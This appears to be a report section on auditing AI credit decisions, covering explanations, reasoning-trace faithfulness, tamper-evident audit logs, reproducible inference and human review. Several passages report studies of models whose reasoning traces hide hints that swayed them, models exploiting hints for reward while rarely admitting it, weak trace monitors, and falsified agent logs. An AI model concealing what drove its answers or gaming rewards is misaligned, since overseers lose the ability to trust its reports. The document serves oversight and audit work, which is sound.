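Two people can explain the same score correctly and still give different reasons. This can happen even with the points-based score. Suppose another applicant earns 3,400, has missed one payment, has been in their job for three years and uses half their card limit. They score 70 and are well short of approval. The lender has to give the main reason for refusing them, so it looks for the factor on which they fall furthest below other people. But it could compare them with all applicants or only with those who just passed:

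| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 18 | +2 | 24 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 34 | −14 | 32 | −12 |
| Time in job | 15 | 14 | +1 | 15 | 0 |
| Card use | 15 | 18 | −3 | 29 | −14 |

The main reason is the missed payment in one comparison and card use in the other. Both sets of differences are valid Shapley values, because in an additive model an input's Shapley value is its points minus the comparison group's average points for that input. The official US commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison.

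The choice matters to the applicant. If the letter gives card use as the reason, they might pay off their card and apply again. That would raise their score by 15 points to 85, and they would still be refused. With a clean payment record instead, they would have scored 90 and their application would have gone to an underwriter. They would need both changes to be approved automatically.

Explanations of opaque models can disagree more, because the software that produces them must replace the inputs it leaves out, and it can do this in different ways. Drawing the replacements at random from other applicants may create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. If the software draws them from similar applicants instead, it may attribute part of the decision to an input that the model ignores, because that input is correlated with one the model uses.

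Other methods train a simple model to imitate the opaque one and then explain the imitation. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gets the original's decision wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even an imitation that always agrees may use different inputs to reach the same answers.

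Rudin criticizes ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS scores depended on race, but COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation can therefore fit a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a tool can treat groups unequally without using race as an input.

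Rudin's objection is strongest against explanations that rely on an imitation of the original model. An exact Shapley calculation uses the original model, so falsehood is less of a problem than the detail lost by reducing a complicated calculation to one number per input. To explain refusals, a lender should choose a method and comparison group in advance, use them for every applicant, and rerun the model with the supposed main reason changed. If the score barely changes, the lender should not put that reason in the refusal letter.

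### Do reasoning traces reveal what drove the answer?

A language model can write a plausible reasoning trace that leaves out what changed its answer. This omission is easy to miss because the trace is in ordinary language and so seems to offer a simpler explanation.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's reasoning trace acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed trace is not necessarily more accurate about what influenced the answer. In another part of the experiment, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

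In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training methods and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

Acknowledgement also varied by the kind of hint, and the models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints in which a user suggested an answer. This is a concern for lenders. If a broker writes "looks like a decline to me" on an application, a language model might recommend refusal because of the comment and then write a trace about the applicant's income instead.

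These percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The experiments still show that an auditor cannot assume a trace is complete, even with the best model tested. Because they use exam questions with planted hints, they cannot show how often a trace about a real loan would omit something important.

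### Visible, faithful and monitorable traces

A trace that omits things may still be useful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish three properties that people often confuse:

- Reasoning is **visible** if someone outside the model can see some version of it.
- A trace is **faithful** if it reflects the internal computation that produced the answer.
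- A behaviour is **monitorable** if a particular person or program can detect it from the trace or the answer more accurately than a simple baseline would.

They also ask whether researchers can locate a small part of the model that causes the behaviour, which is harder still.

One experiment shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs. A language model analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three other models judged its analysis. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It gave the right verdict in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common verdict would have been right in 53%. In one case, all three jurors accepted a fluent explanation of a flaw that could not exist.

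Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the traces were faithful. Removing a pattern of internal activity linked to finding flaws changed 15 of 59 answers, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. Chance could explain a difference this small, so the experiment is better evidence that the jury was a poor judge than that the traces were faithful.

In the other experiment, a prompt falsely stated that an expert favoured a wrong answer. In all 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the model had changed its answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so reading the trace did not improve accuracy. About 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the change failed. The monitor worked on these cases although nobody had established that the traces were faithful.

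A program that reliably flagged recommendations swayed by brokers' comments would be valuable to the lender even if the traces were incomplete. But the lender would need evidence that the program works on loan files, and showing that it catches this problem would not show that it can catch discrimination or invented income.

### Summaries in place of traces

Many customers can see the full reasoning trace only if they host the model themselves. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were giving ordinary customers summaries of their newest models' reasoning rather than the raw text.

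Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove doubts, false starts and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but they did not test any vendor's summaries. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. If a summary resembles the final answer more than the raw trace, an auditor who relies on it will miss most of these acknowledgements.

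Experts do not fully agree on whether trace monitoring is ready for official use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes it among 20 ways to govern AI systems while they are running. A second expert independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 and disagreed with Ansari on only two, including trace monitoring, which the second expert considered less ready.

### What an auditor may conclude

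The evidence supports different conclusions depending on its source:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model and its stored inputs | The exact calculation behind the score | Whether the inputs were true |
| Shapley values from a documented method | How that method divides the score, relative to a stated group | Whether changing an input would change the decision |
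| A rerun with one input changed | How the model responds to that change | Whether the original input was true |
| A full reasoning trace | What the model wrote before answering | Whether that text reflects what drove the answer |
| A vendor's summary | What the vendor disclosed | What the summary omitted or distorted |
| A monitor tested on similar cases | How often it detects one specified behaviour | Other behaviours and unfamiliar cases |

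Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a trace should state which links in the argument they have tested and which they have assumed. An auditor at the lender could write, for example, that the trace for a refused loan mentions only income, that the lender has the full text, and that nobody has tested whether the model relied on anything else. Those statements would support a finding that the record exists, but not that income was the real reason.

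The auditor could then test the broker's influence directly by deleting brokers' comments from 200 past files and running the model again. They would also need to rerun the original files, because some recommendations may change by chance. If 30 recommendations changed without the comments and only two changed when the original files were rerun, the comments almost certainly influenced the model, even if none of the 200 traces mentioned a broker.

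## What must an audit trail contain, and what does it cost?

An auditor can test whether brokers' comments influenced past loan decisions only if the lender's audit trail includes the files, the comments and the model versions. Storing an audit trail is cheap, but the lender also has to decide in advance what to put in it and pay people to read it.

### Five conditions for a usable record

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor must be able to state which action took place, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and how trustworthy the evidence is. Each of these findings needs its own condition.

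Actions must be **recoverable**, meaning that the log has enough detail to reconstruct every action that matters. Nian and colleagues measure this by coverage, the share of these actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields that the log holds for each action. If the lender's agent changes 200 files and the log lists every change but keeps only two of the five fields needed to reconstruct each one, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 40%.

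The log should cover the whole run, including blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. Suppose the agent drafts a refusal letter, a control blocks it because the income check is incomplete, and the agent sends a reworded letter ten seconds later. A log with only the second letter would make this look like a routine refusal. In a sample log from Cheng and colleagues, an email agent records which condition triggers an approval, why it judged that condition met, and that it is waiting for a person.

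**Rules that an auditor can check.** The log must contain the facts that each of the lender's rules depends on.

**Traceable responsibility.** An auditor should be able to trace an action from the software that took it back to the person who assigned the task. For the misread payslip, the chain runs from the agent that sent the letter back through the approval rules, the score and the payslip reader to the manager who put them into use. Logs often identify only the software that acted last.

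Nian and colleagues rank **protection against tampering** on four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts new entries, a log whose entries are linked by hashes, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. The other four conditions depend on this one, because a detailed log is poor evidence if anyone in the IT department could have edited it.

The paper gives no guidance on how much coverage or fidelity is enough, and its researchers have not yet used the five conditions in a complete audit of a working system. The conditions are best treated as a well-argued checklist.

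### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose the lender requires a second person to approve any refusal of a loan above 20,000. Its log records the amount, score, outcome and time of every decision, but not who approved it. An auditor checking a refused application for 40,000 can't tell from the log whether the lender followed the rule.

The answer here is what Nian and colleagues call "undecidable", a third result besides yes and no. They prove that if a field needed to check a rule is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the lender complied. Adding more entries that lack the same field would not help.

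The auditor can still clear refusals of 20,000 or less, because the amount alone shows that the rule does not apply, but can't clear any above that. The approvers' names can be in the refusal entry or in a separate entry for each approval. A single "approved by" field would not be enough if the second name overwrote the first.

The lender should therefore list its rules and the fields needed to check each one before it designs the log. If it has 20 rules and three of them depend on the approver's identity, adding that one field raises the share of checkable rules from 85% to 100%. Adding the field later would not make past refusals checkable against those three rules.

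This method works for rules with a definite test, such as a limit or a required approval. For a rule that letters must not mislead applicants, someone still has to read the letters.

### One complete entry

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action an agent takes. With an identifier and two hashes added, an entry for the applicant with the misread payslip might look like this:

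| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Entry 184,203; application 5117; 3 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Proposed action | Refuse a loan of 8,000 |
| Rules checked | Policy version 12. Score below 90: refuse. Amount above 20,000: does not apply |
| Human approval | None required, none given |
| Action carried out | Application status changed to "refused" |
| Result | Loan database confirmed the change at 10:42:08 |
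| Inputs | Payslip image (file 5117-02 and its hash); extracted income 2,400; credit report 88310; score 85 |
| Software versions | Payslip reader 3.1, prompt 18, scoring model 5.0 |
| Requested by | Automatic decision queue; owner: head of consumer lending; follows entry 184,202 |
| Hash of previous entry | 9f3a… |
| Hash of this entry | c07e… |

An auditor could use this entry to open the payslip image, compare it with the extracted income and find the error in a minute or two. "None required, none given" is more useful than an empty field, which could mean either that nobody approved the refusal or that nobody recorded the approval.

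Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning trace because traces vary between models and versions, and vendors may forbid customers to log them. A lender that wants to investigate the influence of brokers' comments may still choose to keep the traces it can get.

An entry that refers to policy version 12 is useful only if the lender still has that version and knows who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) therefore includes approvals, waivers and sign-offs in the trail, alongside technical records of models, data and tests.

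### How a hash chain exposes a later change

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a record. The same record always gives the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same hash. In a hash chain, the calculation for each record also includes the hash of the previous record.

A toy version, simple enough to do by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses 0.

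| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash if the income becomes 4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted income | 2,400 | 72 | 29 |
| Score | 85 | 7 × 72 + 85 = 589, remainder 7 | 7 × 29 + 85 = 288, remainder 94 |
| Cut-off for refusal | 90 | 7 × 7 + 90 = 139, remainder 42 | 7 × 94 + 90 = 748, remainder 69 |

Suppose an employee tries to hide the misreading by changing the stored income to 4,200. An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 29, but the log has 72, so someone must have changed the entry. If the employee replaces 72 with 29, the second hash no longer matches, so they would have to recalculate every later hash. The last hash would then be 69, and anyone who had noted its original value, 42, would know that the log had changed.

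The lender therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where the employee cannot reach it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a log of 10,000 artificial events. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. It also exposed no forked logs, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions and shows them to different people.

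Sealing the entries in batches of 100 solved the first problem, and publishing a hash of each batch on a public blockchain solved the second. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient. The blockchain is mainly useful when two companies are in dispute and have not agreed in advance on a third party they both trust.

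### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain protects an entry only after it has been written, so the lender's log would contain the wrong income of 2,400 with a valid hash.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this limit with coding agents. The researchers made one agent's harness, which also writes its log, produce false records in 28 runs. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in the other 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28.

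Logs can also have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software. Every entry in those logs was true, but nothing in them showed that entries were missing.

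Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a model from another vendor reached the same conclusion.

Their solution is a second log, which a separate process writes outside the harness's control. It records the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that run, and the files that change. Software then compares the two logs to find events that are missing from the first and entries in the first that may be invented, since the second has no record of them. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

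The harness can defeat part of this check by giving the model the same false information that it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues tried this by changing failed software test results to passes. The second log's record of messages contained the false passes, but the log also recorded each test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

At the lender, a gateway between the agent and the language model could record their messages, and the loan database and email server could independently confirm what the agent did. The experiments covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to lending. Even a perfect second log would show that the payslip reader returned 2,400 but not that the figure was wrong.

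### Delay and storage

Nian and colleagues report the delay that Aegis, a tool built by members of their team, adds to tool calls. Aegis checks each call against the company's rules before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a one-second response. Ten tool calls would add about 83 milliseconds. If a rule holds a call until an employee approves it, the wait will be much longer.

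Recording without checking is faster still. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds per event. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that one processor core can write about 44,600 protected records a second, although each takes 93 times as long to write as a plain log entry. At 25 entries per application, the lender would produce 250,000 entries a month, which one core could write in less than six seconds. These are developers' tests of their own software, but the delays would have to be hundreds of times longer before an applicant noticed.

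*Proof of Execution* (2026) found that the log of a 25-event run compresses to 3.2 kilobytes, and it estimates that the text a model reads during the run can add 10 to 100 times as much. The table below assumes the higher figure, three original documents of one megabyte each per application, and Regulation B's 25-month retention period.

| What the lender keeps | Per application | Per month | After 25 months |
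|---|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 3.2 KB | 32 MB | 0.8 GB |
| Text that the models read | 320 KB | 3.2 GB | 80 GB |
| Original documents | 3 MB | 30 GB | 750 GB |
| Total | 3.3 MB | 33 GB | 831 GB |

If storage costs €0.025 per gigabyte a month, the full archive costs about €21 a month. A second log of the entries and model text would add less than €6 a month, even if it took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. The log that Dai and colleagues built was that large mostly because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. They calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

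The original documents take up about 90% of the space, so a lender trying to save money might delete them first. Deleting them would save about €19 a month but remove the only evidence of the payslip error.

### Time spent reading

Staff time costs far more than storage. If a compliance officer reads the records of 100 applications a month and spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 25 hours. At €30 an hour, that is €750 a month, almost 30 times the cost of storing both logs.

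Dividing a log into fields can reduce the time it takes to investigate a failure. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the check that should have stopped it. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. Reviewing all 79 matches at 30 seconds each would take about 40 minutes. The researchers chose both the failure and the searches, so the time saved in a real investigation could be much smaller.

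A language model could also do some of the reading. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, three models given an agent's log identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the finished code. This is good evidence that logs help an investigator work out what happened.

Neither the models nor people were good at detecting altered logs. In a test of 115 records, each with one careful alteration, the best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from anything other than the agent's own words. A lender should therefore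 rely on hashes and a second log to detect tampering, and use its readers to judge whether the decisions were right.

### Several vendors, and missing logs

The evidence for one loan decision may be spread across a credit bureau, a language-model vendor, an email service and the lender itself. Nian and colleagues warn that perhaps none of these companies holds the complete record, and that details such as times and model versions disappear when someone copies an agent's output into a report or another system. They say that combining partial logs into one reliable verdict is an unsolved problem.

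The lender can narrow the gap by attaching the application number to every outside request and storing the request and the response. It can also require its vendors by contract to keep their own logs and release them for an investigation. This would give an auditor a copy that the lender could not have altered. When Dai and colleagues retrieved one model provider's copies of 708 calls, every one matched their second log exactly. But these copies would not show how a credit bureau calculated its score.

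If part of a log is missing, other evidence may fill the gap. The email server may still have the refusal letter, and the applicant may have the original payslip. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods scored at most 4.2%. Even 24.5% is too low to support a finding against anyone.

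The method also has to be running when the agents write the text, so a company that did not set it up beforehand cannot use it later. If the name of a second approver left no trace, no analysis can recover it. Signing an old log does not prove that it is genuine, because someone could have changed it before it was signed.

### Technical standards for AI logs

Two standards are meant to supply the logging detail that Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was finished; the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international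 standard as a final draft.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the European standard. That is only six months before the Act's duties for credit scoring begin, so providers that wait for the final text will have little time to change their software.

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and which events may reveal a substantial modification or help a deployer monitor the system. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings.

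The draft applies to every sector, so it is unlikely to mention payslips. Its only separate section on recording who reviews results covers remote biometric identification. A provider could therefore follow the finished standard and still sell the lender a log with no field for a second approver, unless the lender asked for one.

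## Can a past AI decision be reproduced exactly?

An auditor with the stored payslip and the right model version can rerun the lender's payslip reader, but it may not return 2,400 again. The same prompt can produce different answers even when the operator has switched off all deliberate randomness. A company that runs its own model can now prevent this, but the model will run somewhat more slowly. For most business decisions, keeping the original output is cheaper and gives an auditor more information.

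### Why answers vary with randomness switched off

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the software then chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

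It often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the arithmetic that most programming languages use:

- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models generally use less precise numbers than this, which makes the rounding errors larger.

The same request would always get the same answer if the additions were always done in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that the order changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A graphics processor works far more efficiently on many requests at once, and its software divides up the additions to suit the batch size. To add four numbers for a single request, two parts of the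 processor might each add a pair and then combine the results: (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, both parts have enough work without sharing a request, so one part adds all four of a request's numbers in turn: ((a + b) + c) + d.

The lender's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the vendor's server at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the same calculation on the same batch repeats exactly, although many engineers had blamed differing answers on processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order.

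A rounding error changes which token a model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed token can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

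Short and confident answers vary less. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and mostly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore extract a clearly printed income the same way nearly every time, but it probably won't write a long credit memo as consistently. Short outputs can still change in ways that matter. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping the requests differently changed the model's instruction to a tool in two of 188 queries. An agent that makes thousands of tool calls a month would probably have this problem regularly.

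*Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists unannounced model updates and changes to the vendor's calculation software, along with batching, as reasons a hosted model's output may vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models repeatedly judged other models' answers. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts still flipped 2.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini's 7.9%.

### Calculations that do not depend on the batch

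In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if every run with the same model, deployment settings, prompt and random number generator state produces bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible token at each position.

The usual remedy is a batch-invariant kernel. A kernel is a small program that runs on the graphics processor, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built a deterministic mode on these kernels later the same month. vLLM, the main alternative to SGLang, has a similar mode.

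Exact reproduction is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up each batch. In the original test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger loss in January. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of them needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and the rate fell by 56% to about 415. In August, *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74%. A company would need more than twice as many processors to make up for a 56% loss, and nearly four times as many for a 74% loss.

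The deterministic modes also don't always work. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes. Three passed every comparison on a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches on a small Gemma model. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change the text. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs more slowly than ordinary processing.

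Three newer methods avoid most of the slow kernels.

LLM-42 generates text as usual and checks it every few dozen tokens by recalculating the latest tokens in a fixed-size block, which keeps the order of additions the same. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected token. It checks only requests marked as needing determinism.

CoRun relies on most standard kernels giving consistent results as long as the batch size stays the same. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size (256 in the tests) while the model generates its answers.

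BlockLock, from November, also fixes the batch size but reads several prompts together. It pads each prompt to a standard width so that the lengths of the other prompts cannot change the calculation.

| Method | Against batch-invariant kernels | Against ordinary processing | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | 2.2 times the throughput, with one deterministic request in 11 | 2% less throughput in the same test | Most requests need determinism |
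| CoRun | 15% to 324% more throughput | 68% more time for one step of writing | Few requests arrive at once |
| BlockLock | 53.5% to 55.0% less time | 5.4% to 6.9% more time | Prompts vary widely in length |

The developers measured their own systems on different models and workloads, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. For example, Qi and colleagues found a CoRun-style method about three times as slow as BlockLock, but they processed only four requests at a time, and CoRun is meant for heavy loads. They also didn't test any mixture-of-experts models like Olava Extract.

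Researchers disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues tested it with an eight-billion-parameter model and found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload. In the CoRun tests, Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens in those tests with a model of similar size and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, so its relative speed may depend on which model a company runs.

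### Is exact replay worth paying for?

The lender would have to process every application deterministically, because it can't know in advance which applicants will complain, and a deterministic rerun may not match an original answer that was produced non-deterministically. It would therefore gain little from LLM-42's ability to make only a few requests deterministic.

The cost may still be modest. By the earlier estimate, running a specialised model on 10,000 contracts a month in full batches would cost roughly $360. A 56% loss of throughput would raise that to about $820, and a 74% loss to about $1,380. BlockLock's overhead would add about $25. The bigger obstacle is that the lender must either host the model or find a vendor that guarantees determinism.

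Storing the original output costs far less. The lender's full archive, including payslip images, costs about €21 a month. The auditor can also answer their first question directly from the log, which already contains the 2,400 that a perfect replay would return.

Exact replay helps when the other party distrusts the log. If an independent expert runs the same model on the same payslip and gets the same output, the lender is unlikely to have invented the entry. Exact replay also removes chance variation from experiments, such as random changes in recommendations in the test of brokers' comments. For this second benefit, the lender needs a deterministic mode only on a test server, where it compares new runs with one another.

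A protected log can prove what the system did at the time, even if running it again would give a different result, and an auditor can compare the extracted income with the payslip without running any model. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which concerns advice to students, therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody can validate the audit logs afterwards if repeated runs ever give different recommendations. But the paper is right that two people with identical details might receive different decisions, and storing both outputs doesn't make that fair.

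A company can run the same case many times on a fixed model version to measure how often an error occurs, which a single exact replay cannot show. Suppose the payslip reader returned 2,400 in all 50 runs. The lender would have a systematic fault to fix, and the fault may have harmed other applicants with similar payslips. If the reader returned 4,200 in 47 runs and 2,400 in three, the applicant was unlucky, and reading each payslip twice would catch many such errors.

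A few runs are not enough, however. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs would all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs would all agree 43% of the time. The lender would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing both answers.

Agents can reach the same decision by different routes, so their tool calls need to be compared as well as their decisions. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 artificial compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for their case, but only 52% and 45% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, including inputs and outputs. If all three runs of a case differed, the score would still be 33%.

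Some of the differences were only in wording, but others changed the evidence Claude found. In one case, the first run looked up earlier fixes under a slightly different name and found nothing, while the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. Claude passed the case to a person all three times, so an auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed the difference.

### Retired models, changed databases and live web pages

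A firm cannot replay a decision if the model that made it no longer exists. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, warns that a vendor can change a hosted model or withdraw the service. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, add that the version a firm validated may not be the one it is running. A contract for a fixed version helps only until the vendor retires that version.

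A lender can at least check for unannounced changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the probabilities it returned. These varied even between identical requests, so the method uses a statistical test for whether a shift is larger than the usual noise.

Downloading the model lets the lender keep it if the vendor withdraws it, but CoRun and BlockLock guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. To be able to replay a decision throughout Regulation B's 25-month retention period, the lender might have to keep an old type of processor and old software working, and skip security updates that could change the arithmetic.

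Even with the original model, a rerun may not reproduce a decision if the data has changed. When the applicant complains after three months, their credit report will have new entries, and any web page that an agent consulted may have changed or disappeared. A rerun with live data shows what the system would decide today. To reproduce the original decision, the lender must have saved the credit report and pages at the time. Khatchadourian points out that saved responses may not be enough for an agent, because it might make a query on the second run that it did not make on the first. The rerun must also use a copy of the lender's systems, because otherwise it could send the applicant a second refusal letter.

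The lender can avoid many of these difficulties by reusing the language model's stored answers. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests this as a way to make a program repeatable when it depends on a vendor's closed model. In the payslip case, the auditor would feed the stored income of 2,400 into the archived points-based score and approval rules, and get 85 points and a refusal every time. This reproduces every step after the misreading without running the language model.

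### Reproducible errors

A deterministic system can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a system that gave the same meaningless output to every prompt would fully meet their definition of determinism. Records that agree across runs can also be incomplete. In a small experiment, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the record of every run, and the records still matched perfectly.

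A replay also does not explain a decision. If the payslip reader returns 2,400 on every run, the auditor knows that the error is stable but not what causes it. Validators would have to test the reader on altered payslips to find the cause.

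## Does human review improve AI decisions?

Rerunning the payslip reader can confirm a suspected mistake, but to catch it before the refusal goes out, the lender would need an employee to check the file. On average, people decide better with AI than without it, but they often do worse than the AI alone.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

Suppose the lender's underwriters make the right decision on 80% of files alone, the scoring system on 90%, and underwriters who see the score on 86%. Seeing the score makes the underwriters six percentage points more accurate, but their decisions are still four points less accurate than the system's own.

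Researchers call it human augmentation when a person working with AI outperforms the person alone. Human-AI synergy is harder to achieve because the combination must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is the relevant test where law or ethics rules out full automation. A lender that is free to automate should look for synergy, since otherwise it could use whichever of the two performs better alone.

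*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The results below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

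| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The loss on the second comparison looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have grown. The 2026 estimate of that loss also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

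*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 results make it less likely that this was a sign of the loss disappearing as AI and its users improved.

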